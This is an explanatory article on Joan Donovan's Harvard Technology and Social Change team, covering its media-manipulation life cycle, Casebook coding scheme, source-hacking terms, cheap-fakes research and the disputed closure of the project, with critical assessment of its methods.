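# Joan Donovan's Technology and Social Change team and its influence on disinformation research

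## Who was in Joan Donovan's team, and why did it close?

Joan Donovan is an American sociologist who studies how people use the internet to push stories, slogans and falsehoods into public debate. From 2019 to 2023 she directed the Technology and Social Change project (TaSC), a research team at Harvard Kennedy School's Shorenstein Center on Media, Politics and Public Policy. The team wrote case studies of manipulation campaigns, named the tactics it found, and taught journalists to recognise them. News organisations often quoted Donovan in those years, and she testified before Congress in 2020 and 2021. Harvard closed the project in August 2023, and she and the university give very different reasons for the closure.

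### What the team meant by manipulation

The team used the word "disinformation", but its main term was the broader "media manipulation". *The Media Manipulation Casebook Code Book* (2020), the Technology and Social Change Project's manual for classifying its case studies, defines media manipulation as a process in which people exploit particular features of an information system to win public attention and influence public debate by "deceptive, creative, or unfair means". "Media" here covers any artifact of communication, including forum posts and newspaper articles. The team added that manipulation is "not inherently good or bad". Activists whose government censors the press may have to manipulate a social network to be heard at all, and violent extremists can use the same network and tactics to make hateful ideas look mainstream.

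In *The Lifecycle of Media Manipulation*, a 2020 handbook chapter for journalists, Donovan called disinformation a subgenre of that category, which she defined as the creation and distribution of intentionally false information for political ends. She wanted technologists, reporters and policymakers to agree on it as a distinct category because they would have to work together against it. The glossary on the team's website, the Media Manipulation Casebook, has a broader definition. It covers misleading as well as false information, and it includes profit and the wish to discredit someone as possible motives alongside politics. Inventing celebrity deaths to sell advertising would therefore count as disinformation under the glossary's definition but not the chapter's.

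The team said it preferred the broad term because it covered disinformation, "information operations" and "influence operations", which let the researchers compare a wider variety of cases. Donovan hints at another, probably better, reason in her chapter. To call something disinformation, a researcher has to show that it is false and that whoever made it knew it was false, and intent is very hard to prove for an anonymous post. Donovan conceded that the exact purpose of a single artifact can be difficult to know. An investigator can still work out who circulated it, where and how, and can look for visible signs of manipulation such as a concealed source, a deceptive edit or a network of bots. The broad term also covers campaigns in which nothing is false, since the code book's list of tactics includes leaks of sensitive documents as well as forgeries.

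This definition is so broad that "creative" means could describe a good advertising stunt, and it offers no clear line between ordinary persuasion and manipulation. The team did distinguish manipulation from what it called media control, the top-down power that states and companies exercise by blocking websites, running censorship agencies, or owning and licensing the press. A government that uses fake accounts to drown out a news site is therefore engaged in manipulation, which the team studied, while shutting the site down would be media control.

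### From Occupy to Harvard

Donovan came to disinformation research with a PhD in sociology and science studies (the study of how people make and use scientific knowledge and technology), which she completed at the University of California San Diego in 2015, according to Boston University's *Joan Donovan* profile. She had meant to write about stigma and mental illness. As she recalled in the Wenner-Gren Foundation's webinar *Criticism Inside, Alternatives Alongside* (2020), some of the medical sociologists in her department had moved on, and she was looking for a project when the Occupy protests reached Los Angeles in 2011. She went along and took field notes. She was struck that the movement was organising itself on telephone conference calls while social media companies were advertising their products as tools of liberation.

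She then took a postdoctoral post at the University of California, Los Angeles, where she and the sociologist Aaron Panofsky studied how white supremacists talk about the results of their DNA ancestry tests. After a leading sociology journal rejected their paper, they released it as a preprint just before a conference in August 2017, which fell on the same weekend as the Unite the Right rally in Charlottesville. By Donovan's account, more than a hundred news articles followed. The experience taught her to be brief and exact with reporters, because they were going to quote her, but it also left her somewhat uneasy about presenting work in public before her peers had vetted it.

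By then she had moved to Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute in New York, where she led the work on media manipulation in 2017-18, according to the institute's *Joan Donovan* page. Alice Marwick, a communication scholar, had led the project before her, with Becca Lewis as research analyst, according to their author note for the Columbia Journalism Review. Under Donovan, the project, which the institute called the Media Manipulation Initiative, had fourteen researchers. That count comes from Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University's Kennedy School* (2023), a complaint that her lawyers sent to Harvard and to the US Secretary of Education. The complaint is partisan, and where the lawyers cite no other evidence their source is Donovan herself, but it is the fullest account of her career and funding.

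The Initiative's members took what they called a sociotechnical approach, studying the design of platforms and search engines together with the incentives people have to game them. In May 2018 Data & Society (2018) announced new money for the Initiative from Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the foundation of craigslist's founder, and from the News Integrity Initiative at the City University of New York. Part of the money was to expand a "Global Media Manipulation Casebook", so the project for which TaSC became best known was under way in New York before TaSC existed. The institute released two other reports from the Initiative that month. In one, Francesca Tripodi examined how conservative Christians in Virginia look for and interpret news; in the other, Whitney Phillips interviewed journalists about how their coverage can give extremists the audience they want. Neither Tripodi nor Phillips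 appears among the Casebook's main contributors at Harvard. Donovan's Harvard team shared much of its outlook with this earlier and larger group, and any measure of the team's influence has to take that into account.

The Shorenstein Center's director at the time recruited Donovan, and after six months of negotiation she started on December 10, 2018, on a one-year contract. The formal offer included no research money, but early in 2019 she secured $700,000 from the Miami Foundation, which paid for researchers, an administrator and her own salary. The center promoted her to research director in 2020, but she remained a staff member and never became a Harvard professor.

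Donovan says she raised $12 million in all. Her lawyers itemise about $8.5 million of grants and gifts from five donors whose names they redacted, including $5 million from a single donor. One funder named Donovan as a "key person" and could stop paying if she left and Harvard failed to find a satisfactory replacement. Another would judge progress partly by how often other people cited the work. The funders listed on the Media Manipulation Casebook's *About Us* page are Craig Newmark Philanthropy, the Open Society, Ford, Hewlett, MacArthur and Miami foundations, the Democracy Fund, Lydia Shorenstein and the University of Ottawa. No social media company is listed, and Donovan says she turned down Facebook's offers to fund her research.

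The team's main outputs were these:

- The Media Manipulation Casebook, an online collection of case studies that follow each campaign through a five-stage "life cycle".
- Donovan and Friedberg's *Source Hacking* (2019), a report on how manipulators hide the origin of material from journalists. Data & Society published it, although both authors had already moved to Harvard.
- *Meme Wars* (2022), a book by Donovan, Emily Dreyfuss and Brian Friedberg about online political subcultures in the United States.
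- The News Leaders program, which gathered small groups of senior journalists to work on the problem of misinformation.
- A newsletter, *Meme War Weekly*, and a webinar series, *Big, If True*.
- Research on the social and financial costs of misinformation, on disinformation about race, and on false medical claims.
- Early work on FBarchive, a searchable archive of internal Facebook documents.

Donovan and Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, disagree about who deserves credit for FBarchive. Donovan says she launched the project and invited Sweeney to collaborate. Sweeney says she was in charge of it from the start, according to *Misinformation Expert Joan Donovan Calls for Investigation Into HKS* (Montgomery, 2023), an article in Harvard's student newspaper, the Crimson.

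### The members

Brian Friedberg worked at Data & Society as an ethnographer of online political communities before he became a senior researcher at TaSC. He has a master's degree in cultural production from Brandeis University. At TaSC he studied anonymous forums, alternative media and the factions that gather around them, combining close ethnographic observation with open-source intelligence, which involves tracing people and posts through public records. He is still at Harvard, where, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Brian Friedberg* page, he works on 2026 Voting Information Trends, a project that pairs survey and behavioural data with media analysis. He is also a doctoral student in social anthropology and is developing a book on political commentary and the 2028 presidential election.

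Emily Dreyfuss, TaSC's senior editor, came from journalism. She had been a local newspaper reporter, an editor at CNET and a senior writer and editor at WIRED, and had helped launch the technology publication Protocol. She later directed the Shorenstein Center's News Lab, according to the center's *Emily Dreyfuss* page. By 2026 she had returned to journalism full time as culture editor of the San Francisco Standard and host of its podcast, *Pacific Standard Time*.

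Gabrielle Lim studied information controls, the ways governments and others restrict what people can read and say online. While at TaSC she was also a research fellow at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital censorship and surveillance. The code book's distinction between manipulation and control belongs to her field. Her influence is clearer in the case of a 2019 paper on "sociotechnical security" that she wrote with Matt Goerzen and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, which the team cited as one of the foundations of its method.

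Several others already had reputations when they joined. Jane Lytvynenko had been a senior reporter at BuzzFeed News, where she developed a way to publish quick debunks during breaking news. At Harvard, she built training for people who investigate disinformation. Robert Faris used computational methods to study whole media ecosystems, which made him something of an exception in a group of ethnographers, writers and editors. According to the Shorenstein Center's *Our Team* page, Brandi Collins-Dexter, the associate director, had run media and economic justice campaigns at the racial justice organisation Color Of Change and wrote *Black Skinhead*, a book on Black political identity.

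Dreyfuss, Lytvynenko, Faris and Collins-Dexter were established before Donovan hired them, and Lim had a second research affiliation throughout, so TaSC was not a school of Donovan's students. The research fellows were closer to trainees. Jennifer Nilsen joined after finishing a master's in public policy at the Kennedy School in 2020, having worked for the Minneapolis public schools and for human rights and youth organisations. Kaylee Fagan had a master's in political science from Columbia University and did freelance reporting on online communities while working for the team. Friedberg falls between the two groups, since he held a master's degree well before he came to this subject but developed his method in years of joint work with Donovan.

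WBUR's *Joan Donovan files whistleblower complaint against Harvard* (2023) reports that, according to the Kennedy School, most of the researchers stayed on in research roles when the project ended. The careers of Friedberg and Dreyfuss are consistent with that. Donovan left, and Just Security's *Joan Donovan* author page lists her as an assistant professor of journalism and emerging media studies at Boston University and co-director of the Critical Internet Studies Institute.

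### The closure

In August 2022 the Kennedy School's dean, Douglas Elmendorf, told Donovan that her project would have to end. It stopped work a year later. Donovan blames Meta, Facebook's parent company, and alleged in her 2023 disclosure that the school had acted to protect donors with ties to it. She relies on the timing of events and on Elmendorf's friendship with Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive. In October 2021 Donovan discussed leaked Facebook documents with a council of Kennedy School donors. She says Elliot Schrage, Facebook's former head of communications, angrily attacked her reading of them during the discussion. That December the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Facebook's founder and his wife, pledged $500 million to Harvard.

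Harvard called the allegations false. In NHPR's *Disinformation researcher says Harvard pushed her out to protect Meta*, its spokesman said that faculty must lead research projects, that TaSC's original faculty leader had left, and that the school could not find another. Montgomery reported Donovan's reply that nobody had told her of the rule and that Harvard routinely made exceptions. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative denied any involvement. The Massachusetts attorney general was reviewing her complaint in December 2023, according to Times Higher Education's *Harvard accused of pushing out scholar to please Facebook founder* (2023).

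Eleven former team members told Stephanie M. Lee, for her Chronicle of Higher Education article "The Distortions of Joan Donovan" (June 2024), that they had seen no evidence of pressure from Meta, though they might not have known about private pressure on a dean. A recording of the donors' meeting is stronger evidence against Donovan. She had declared that Schrage "monopolized the discussion", but in the video he speaks for three minutes and she answers, uninterrupted, for five and a half, according to passages reprinted in Hot Air's *Leading misinformation expert accused of misinformation* (2024). This damages her account of the meeting but does not settle why the school acted. Donovan told Lee that she stood by her declaration.

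## How did the team investigate a manipulation campaign?

Donovan's team investigated a campaign by reconstructing it in order, starting with who planned it and ending with what those people did after someone tried to stop them. The researchers divided each reconstruction into five stages, which they called the media manipulation life cycle. They borrowed the form from "data life cycle" models, which describe how people should gather and use data, and drew the content from three years of fieldwork on how journalists, civil society groups and technologists were coping with manipulation.

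### The five stages

In stage 1, planning, researchers record who came up with the campaign, where they discussed it and what they wanted from it. The operators are usually a small group, and they often prepare images or videos for other people to post as "evidence". They may talk on 4chan, an anonymous message board, or in private groups on chat services such as Discord and WhatsApp, which researchers cannot always enter legally or ethically. In Nieman Reports' *A Blueprint for Documenting and Debunking Misinformation Campaigns* (2020), the team acknowledged that researchers often learn of the planning only afterwards. For instance, they know how extensively the far right organised the Unite the Right rally because the media collective Unicorn Riot published leaked chats.

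In stage 2, seeding, operators and willing helpers spread slogans, forged documents or misleading videos on social media, forums and fringe news sites. They hope to get enough people talking to make the subject look newsworthy or the public look alarmed about it. The posts are the evidence for this stage. The team thought civil society groups were often the first to notice them, because these groups know the communities a campaign is likely to attack.

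Stage 3 covers the responses of influential outsiders, including politicians, companies, activists and journalists. The team called it a turning point because a campaign almost always becomes most visible after such people react to it. Even a hostile reaction can help the campaign. For example, an accurate article exposing an obscure hoax may bring it a wider audience.

Stage 4, mitigation, covers attempts to limit the damage, such as fact checks, account suspensions, lawsuits and new regulations. In stage 5, the operators adjust, for example by opening new accounts, switching to coded language or altering a video so that automatic filters miss it. If the adjustment works, it serves as the planning for another campaign, and the researcher starts again at stage 1.

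The team's example of platforms interrupting this process is *Plandemic*, a 2020 film that blamed Covid-19 on a plot by powerful elites. Platforms took it down after almost two million views. Its promoters announced the sequel, *Plandemic: Indoctornation*, in advance, so the platforms were ready for it and it received far less attention. The team credited the platforms' preparation, although a sequel might have drawn a smaller audience anyway.

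The numbered stages can overlap. In its code book, the Technology and Social Change Project put critical reporting in the mainstream press under stage 3, and fact-checking and investigative reporting under stage 4, so an article exposing a hoax could belong to either.

Investigators rarely encounter the five stages of a campaign in order. Donovan advised them to look for any one stage and then trace the campaign backward and forward from there. They often start in the middle, because planning is private and early posts look much like other people's, while a politician's remark or a wave of suspended accounts is easy to see. But someone who works backward may mistake the earliest surviving post for the origin.

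### Long observation and saved evidence

To recognise planning or seeding, a researcher has to know how a community normally behaves. The team learned this through investigative digital ethnography, which combines a reporter's search for specific facts with an ethnographer's long observation of a group's rituals, beliefs and culture (Friedberg, *Investigative Digital Ethnography*, 2020). The investigator follows one central topic, either as news breaks or after the event, and must eventually stop collecting and start analysing. The ethnographer also keeps watching during quiet periods between events. Friedberg argued that a series of investigations can bring out details that did not seem significant in any one of them.

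Much of this work consists of learning a community's vocabulary, so that a researcher can tell when an apparent joke is really an instruction. *Giving Voice to Underrepresented Communities Online Through Investigative Digital Ethnography* (Blevins, 2024) describes a journalism course that drew on Friedberg's primer and had students learn a community's slang, acronyms and code words by watching without taking part.

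The team also had little faith in the large anonymised datasets that platforms gave to researchers. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) had similar complaints about access, listing poor transparency and the lack of rules for sharing data among the main obstacles to research on influence operations. Even a complete dataset from one platform might not reveal why a thousand accounts used the same phrase on the same day, but a researcher who had been reading a forum elsewhere the night before might know.

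Observation was only part of the evidence. The team's researchers also used:

- screenshots and archived copies of web pages;
- data collected from platforms, and graphs of the connections between accounts;
- website registration records and IP addresses;
- forensic analysis of malicious software;
- reports by security companies, platforms, journalists and academics.

The team compared its sources to see whether they supported the same account of events. Saving material early was essential because campaign operators and platforms can delete it at any time. The Global Investigative Journalism Network gives investigators similar advice, and suggests logging when each account appeared and when each post went up to make the timeline easy to see.

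The ethnographic part is the hardest for other researchers to check. They can look at the same screenshot, but they cannot easily gain the years of familiarity that led the first researcher to read it as a call to action. For every case, the team asked whether others could repeat the data collection and analysis, which must sometimes have been impossible for deleted posts and private chats.

### How a case entered the Casebook

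The team chose cases for novelty, scale and evidence. A case was novel if it involved new tactics or a new combination of them, exploited a different weakness, had unfamiliar operators or targets, or showed operators adapting to measures such as bans. To judge scale, researchers looked at press coverage, likes and shares, the number of platforms involved and whether any institution had responded. The evidence had to be strong enough to support an analysis of the tactics, and any secondary sources had to be reliable.

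The team defined manipulation very broadly, but on the Media Manipulation Casebook's methods page it added that a case should involve people using technology to conceal who they are, how a group is behaving or whether content is accurate. This condition would exclude a clever but honest advertising stunt, which the definition alone seems to include.

The person writing a case set it out as a chronology and then coded it by attaching labels from a fixed list, so that readers could filter and compare cases. The 2020 code book has nine variables besides the case's name, region and date, and a coder could choose several values for each of the nine.

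| Variable | What the coder records | Examples of values |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The overall plan | Trading up the chain, astroturfing, meme war |
| Tactics | Actions that serve the plan | Forgery, bots, keyword squatting |
| Network terrain | Where the campaign ran | 4chan, Twitter, blogs |
| Vulnerabilities | Conditions that the campaign exploited | Prejudice, breaking news event, election period |
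| Attribution | Who planned it or took part | Pranksters, partisans, influencers |
| Targets | Whom it meant to discredit or disrupt | Politician, activist group, individual |
| Observable outcomes | What visibly resulted | Media exposure, political adoption, harassment |
| Mitigation | What others did to contain it | Debunking, account suspension, lawsuit |
| Campaign adaptation | How the operators reacted | Tactical adjustment, tactical redeployment |

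One case in the Media Manipulation Casebook concerns the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. A photograph of someone who had nothing to do with the attack moved from 4chan into the media when Infowars, a conspiracy site, picked it up. In the table's terms, the case had an "active crisis" (the shooting) as the vulnerability, muddying the waters as the strategy, and misidentification and harassment as the outcomes.

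Every case went through at least two rounds of coding, first by its author and then by a member of the team. They discussed any differences, and if they still disagreed, another member coded the case and the three of them settled it. This process guards against careless labelling, but it does not measure how often two people working independently would choose the same labels, because the first coder had written the case and the coders resolved differences by discussion.

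Coders could enter "Unclear" when they lacked enough evidence, and the team expected to do this often for attribution. The rule was sensible because people in this field are quick to blame Russia or a troll farm. For adaptation, however, the list has a single value, "unclear or no adaptation", which covers both campaigns that stopped and campaigns whose next move nobody saw. Researchers therefore can't use that variable to work out how often operators give up.

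The team based its labels on the cases it already had. The 2020 list, for example, includes "Extremists (right wing)" under attribution but has no label for a government. The Media Manipulation Casebook later included a propaganda campaign in Egypt, in which pro-regime influencers leaked pictures of an executed militant, apparently to coincide with a television series that the security services had paid for. No label on the 2020 list exactly describes the state's role in that campaign. The team planned to revise the labels as it added cases, but the Casebook is now an online archive that is no longer updated.

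### The whistleblower's name

Donovan's handbook chapter follows one campaign through all five stages. In 2019 an anonymous whistleblower filed a complaint about President Donald Trump's dealings with Ukraine, which led to Trump's first impeachment. Right-wing and conspiracy-minded influencers made a concerted effort to publicise a name and photograph that they said were the whistleblower's.

Donovan treats planning and seeding together and gives no separate evidence of the planning. When her account begins, the name is already on blogs, forums, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube. A distinctive name works like a hashtag, because anyone who hears it can search for it. People who searched for this one found a lot of material from conspiracy theorists. The campaign still lacked a large news organisation to repeat the name to a wider audience.

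Centrist and left-leaning outlets did not print the name, even though the story could have brought them a lot of traffic. Donovan attributes this largely to journalists' duty to protect anonymous sources, which extends to whistleblowers. Those outlets that reported on the effort generally described it as an attempt to manipulate the debate about the complaint.

YouTube and Facebook removed content that used the name, and Twitter stopped it from trending. But Google still returned thousands of links to conspiracy blogs, so anyone who already knew what to search for could easily find the material.

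The operators then circulated pictures of a different man who looked like the one in the original photograph, and claimed that the whistleblower was friendly with establishment Democrats. The new pictures showed Alexander Soros, whose father, the investor George Soros, is a frequent subject of conspiracy theories. This version also failed to attract press attention.

Trump then retweeted an article containing the original name to his 68 million followers, after his campaign's official account had posted it. Major news organisations could ignore a conspiracy blog but not the president, so a wave of coverage followed. The outlets still removed or covered up the name, but their audiences now knew there was a name to look for. Social media users demanded that the whistleblower testify in the impeachment hearings and listed the name alongside other possible witnesses, which made people more likely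 to come across it. Donovan reports that searches for the name were rising, and she treats this as the start of a new cycle.

Donovan places the retweet in stage 5, among the manipulators' adjustments, which implies that Trump or his staff ran the campaign or at least took part in it. If they were outsiders who took up a story they liked, the retweet was a response and belongs in stage 3, where the code book places politicians who adopt a campaign's narrative. Donovan offers no evidence that Trump's staff coordinated with the earlier influencers, so she has not established that the retweet belongs in stage 5.

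### What a sequence of events can show

The case gives strong evidence that Trump's retweet caused news coverage, since the reporters were writing about the retweet itself. Donovan also concludes that restraint by newsrooms and platforms had largely contained the name until then. This is plausible but much harder to show, because the name might have stayed among Trump's most committed supporters even without that restraint. A researcher would need a comparison to test this, such as a similar name that newsrooms did print, or figures for the name's spread before and after each platform acted. Donovan gives no such figures, and no dates for the individual steps.

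The Media Manipulation Casebook's list of methods includes process tracing, which tests an explanation for a single event by checking whether the evidence contains each step the explanation requires. This can work when the steps are close together and leave records, as when a newspaper article links to a forum post. It is much less convincing over longer periods. One Casebook summary concerns a video clip that Republican operatives took out of context in the last two weeks of the 2020 campaign to make Joe Biden appear to boast of voter fraud. According to the summary, the clip served a wider voter-fraud narrative that "ultimately led to" the attack on the US Capitol. Many rioters did believe that the election had been stolen, but a study of one clip from those two weeks cannot show how much the narrative contributed to the attack, let alone how much the clip did.

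The Technology and Social Change Project warned readers that its Casebook was neither exhaustive nor representative, and advised them not to extrapolate trends from it. The team deliberately looked for campaigns with reach and visible outcomes, so adding more cases under the same rules would not make the collection representative. If most of the successful campaigns in the Casebook used forged documents, that could mean forgery is very effective, or that thousands of other forgeries failed and never came up for selection.

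The method also does not measure belief. The code book lists six observable outcomes: media exposure, political adoption, recognition by the target, harassment, misidentification and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Some of these seriously harm the people concerned, but none shows whether anyone changed their mind.

### Counting attention instead

*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026), a study from Clemson University, shows what it takes to measure even the attention a campaign gets. It examines Storm-1516, a campaign that researchers attribute to Russian-aligned actors. The paper uses its own model, "narrative laundering", in which operators place a story, pass it through increasingly respectable-looking sources, and succeed when genuine users start to repeat it. It does not use the life cycle or cite the team's work.

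Between July 2023 and December 2024, the campaign released eleven false stories claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had bought luxuries such as yachts, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy together with Cartier, for example, before the story about it, so the researchers could track each story by counting posts on X that contained both his name and the relevant luxury term. For each story, they compared the number of posts in the four weeks before its release with the numbers in the week of release and the four weeks after.

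Posts with the stories' keywords rose from less than 0.1% of all posts about the couple to about 7.6% in the first week, then fell to about 1% in the second. The stories' share of Google search interest related to Zelenskyy rose by about five percentage points in the first week and was still slightly raised in the third.

The researchers also used a language model to classify 40,000 posts to check whether the stories had merely displaced other accusations of corruption, and found that they had not. The share of posts suggesting that Zelenskyy was corrupt rose from about 10% to 17% in the week of a release, then returned to its usual level. Over the eighteen months, the increase averaged roughly one post in every hundred about him.

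Warren and colleagues acknowledge that these figures show the effect of the stories only if nothing else relevant happened in the same weeks. That assumption is fairly safe for the keywords, because their use rose after all eleven stories and it is hard to think of another reason for thousands of people to connect Zelenskyy with Cartier. The assumption is less safe for the corruption figures, because accusations also surged in some weeks when the campaign had released no story about Zelenskyy's purchases. The language model also missed about four in ten of the posts that human coders judged to be accusations.

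The Clemson team also chose not to measure belief. Earlier studies had looked for effects of Russian campaigns on attitudes and voting and found none. In an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill argued that the operators want to change what people talk about, and that politicians may then mistake the conversation for public opinion. The Clemson study supports the first half of that argument but did not test whether politicians were misled. People who search for "Zelenskyy Bugatti" may also do so because the story sounds absurd, not necessarily because they believe it.

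Counting posts also shows how little of the conversation consisted of fact checks, which the Casebook's labels cannot show. Fact-checkers responded to nearly all of the eleven stories, often quickly, so a Casebook coder could have entered "debunking" for almost every one. Yet only 0.3% of the posts in the Clemson sample were fact checks of the corruption claims, while 10.3% supported the claims. The fact checks may still have persuaded the people who read them.

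Donovan's team could have tried something similar with the whistleblower's name, which was as distinctive a search term as "Cartier". Weekly counts of posts and searches would have shown whether interest fell when YouTube and Facebook acted, and how much it jumped after the retweet. Coincidence would have been harder to rule out with one campaign than with eleven releases, but Donovan could have supported her account of containment with data.

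The Clemson researchers could not have started without the slower kind of investigation, because they needed to know which stories belonged to Storm-1516 and when each had first appeared. They drew on a report by Viginum, the French government's unit for detecting foreign digital interference, which had traced 77 of the campaign's stories and found that paid influencers, rather than bot networks, did most of the spreading.

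## Which terms did the team introduce, and what do they describe?

*Source Hacking*, a 2019 report by Donovan and Friedberg, describes how manipulators hide the origin of material from journalists. Donovan and Friedberg wanted to replace words such as "trolling" and "trending", which they thought people used loosely for organised campaigns, with more exact terms. They sorted eight cases from 2016 to 2018 under four techniques: viral sloganeering, leak forgery, evidence collages and keyword squatting. Seven cases concern American politics, and the eighth is a release of real and forged files aimed at Emmanuel Macron during the 2017 French presidential election.

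### The four techniques of source hacking

Viral sloganeering means spreading a divisive message as a short slogan until news outlets or institutions respond. In October 2017, anonymous 4chan users planned to post plain flyers reading "It's OK to be white" on American campuses, with nothing on them to reveal a link to white supremacists. They expected people to condemn the flyers as racist, which would make the press look hostile to a harmless-sounding sentence. Student and local papers covered the flyers, followed by national outlets, and a year later a member of Australia's parliament put the slogan in a motion. Donovan and Friedberg argue that all eight campaigns succeeded by hiding their sources from the eventual mainstream audience. The flyer campaign doesn't quite fit, because the Washington Post and the Boston Globe both identified 4chan as the source and the slogan kept spreading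 anyway.

Leak forgery means faking a document and releasing it as though it had leaked from the target's files. In December 2017, Omar Navarro, a Republican candidate for Congress in California, posted a letter that appeared to show his opponent, Maxine Waters, planning to let 41,000 immigrants settle in her district in return for a bank's donation. The letter got little attention until Waters publicly asked Twitter to remove it and the Los Angeles Times covered her response. Twitter's preview of the image cropped out a web address at the bottom that led to 8chan, an anonymous forum similar to 4chan.

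An evidence collage is a single image that combines screenshots, photographs and captions to look like the findings of an investigation. Some of the material is usually genuine. After a white supremacist drove into counter-protesters at the Charlottesville rally in August 2017 and killed Heather Heyer, 4chan users made collages falsely blaming a left-leaning student. They had found an old registration for the car in his father's name. Gateway Pundit and other right-wing sites ran the story, and the family had to hide for several days. The collage looked like the work of many people, but two of the screenshots showed the same battery level, time and open apps, so they probably came from one person's phone.

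Keyword squatting means filling a little-used search term, hashtag or account name with one's own material, so that people who look it up later find that material first. Antifa, a loose network of anti-fascist activists, was an easy target because it had no verified presence on social media. When Facebook removed a page for a Boston antifa group in February 2017, two fake pages quickly appeared. That July, Fox News interviewed a maker of parody "Boston Antifa" videos as if he were a genuine member.

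An appendix to *Source Hacking* divides a campaign into six steps, from opportunity to adaptation. The sequence looks like an early version of the five-stage life cycle, but it covers only the manipulators' actions and has no separate step for how journalists and platforms respond.

### The trail of "Jobs Not Mobs"

"Jobs Not Mobs" is the team's clearest example of a slogan moving from an online forum to a president. Donovan and Friedberg drew much of the story from a New York Times investigation. Twitter users began combining the two words in 2018, as the midterm elections approached. On October 12, a meme with the slogan appeared on r/The_Donald, a Reddit forum for Trump's supporters. Users there worked on images and video clips to go with it, including out-of-context footage of unrest at rallies and of supposed migrant caravans. Small right-wing news sites and prominent influencers took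 up the slogan. On October 21, Trump tweeted "#JOBSNOTMOBS!" with an uncredited video from YouTube. Fox News then presented the phrase as his new midterm message.

The trail shows that Trump's supporters were using the slogan at least nine days before he did. His tweet also used someone else's video, so his staff are very unlikely to have thought of the phrase independently.

It does not show who brought the slogan to Trump's attention, or whether the work on Reddit made any difference. Twitter users had used the phrase before the Reddit meme appeared, so influencers might have spread it without the forum's help. The idea behind it was also familiar from conservative commentators, who had long called left-wing protesters a mob. Fox News published an opinion piece on that theme on October 13, the day after the meme. The message may well have travelled from television to Reddit and back. Donovan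 and Friedberg also mention "significant bot activity" on Twitter, but they do not say how much of the traffic came from bots or who ran them.

Donovan and Friedberg argue that anonymous slogans let public figures avoid the risk of openly backing something that white supremacists had written. That describes the campus flyers well, but Donovan and Friedberg offer no evidence that white supremacists wrote "Jobs Not Mobs", so it is also hard to say what anyone hid in that case.

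### Cheap fakes and AI fakes

A deepfake is a video altered with machine learning, for example by swapping one person's face for another's. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, Paris and Donovan (2019) placed deepfakes at one end of a spectrum and "cheap fakes" towards the other. More people can use the less sophisticated techniques. Cheap fakes include edited photographs, lookalikes, and sped-up or slowed-down footage, such as the 2019 video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, appear drunk.

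Some cheap fakes need no editing. In rural India, a video shared with false claims about what it showed and when fed rumours of child kidnapping, and violence followed. Software that looks for traces of editing is little use in such cases because nobody has altered the video. This is partly why Paris and Donovan thought deepfakes were not a new threat to democracy. They argued that a recording becomes evidence only when people with authority accept and interpret it. Better detection alone would therefore not solve the problem, and it might give a few experts more power to decide what counts as true.

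The team was not consistent about what the term covers. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Code Book* (2020) limits cheap fakes to conventional editing and has a separate label for "recontextualized media", so the Indian video would be a cheap fake in the 2019 report but not in the Casebook. Counts of cheap fakes will therefore vary widely depending on the definition used.

For several years, evidence suggested that cheap fakes were a more common problem than deepfakes. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* entry cites an NPR report that deepfakes were largely absent from the 2020 US presidential election because cheap fakes worked well enough. In the 2024 election, the News Literacy Project found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. In BusinessWorld's *'Cheapfakes', not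 deepfakes, spread election lies in India*, a researcher who studies WhatsApp in India said that "maybe 1%" of the content he had seen during that country's 2024 election was AI-generated. Cheap fakes were still more common in the Philippines in May 2025, when Gonzales and Chua (2025), in *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*, counted 24 cheap fakes and 11 deepfakes among 35 fact checks of altered media.

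LSE's *Seeing is believing* (2025) describes samples of visual misinformation that researchers collected from social media feeds. AI-generated content made up most of the American sample but less than half of the Belgian, French and British samples.

AI fakes have since become a large part of fact-checkers' work. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which pools figures from fact-checking organisations, counted AI-made or AI-altered content in 252 of 1,605 articles in December 2025, a record at the time (EDMO, 2026). The share dropped in May 2026 and returned to 15% in June, which EDMO attributed mainly to a craze for AI-generated videos of fans at the football World Cup. Two of the five most widespread false stories in September involved AI-generated content, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026). In Britain, AI-generated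 falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything the charity Full Fact checks (*What's the harm?*, 2026).

Those percentages are shares of all fact checks, including checks of written claims with no picture or recording. They also depend on what fact-checkers choose to examine, so they do not show that AI fakes have overtaken cheap fakes. They do rule out, for these organisations, the American ratio of 2024, which was seven cheap fakes to every AI fake. At that ratio, if AI fakes were 15% of the total, cheap fakes would be more than 100%.

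More AI content does not necessarily mean more political deception. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 91,452 posts that X users had flagged as misleading and found that the AI-generated ones were more often about entertainment than the others. The World Cup craze also suggests that the word "cheap" no longer distinguishes cheap fakes from deepfakes very well. Making a deepfake took money and skill in 2019, but ordinary fans can now make AI videos in large numbers.

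Cheap fakes can mislead even people who distrust them. *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 participants, compared a deepfake, a cheap fake and an out-of-context video, all showing the same politician with the same false message. Participants found the deepfake and the cheap fake hard to believe, but both still misled them about the facts. The deepfake also lowered their opinion of the politician.

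### Factions, meme wars and January 6

The team also had terms for the people who spread such material and for what they did together. The Media Manipulation Casebook's code book defines a networked faction as a loose coalition whose members share some but not all political positions, meet mostly online and sometimes act as one political force. Common phrases, hashtags and memes hold it together, and it can break up when the political situation changes. A meme war is the deliberate spreading of political memes to persuade people, build a community or promote a campaign's story. The team's book *Meme Wars* follows these wars from the Occupy protests to the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

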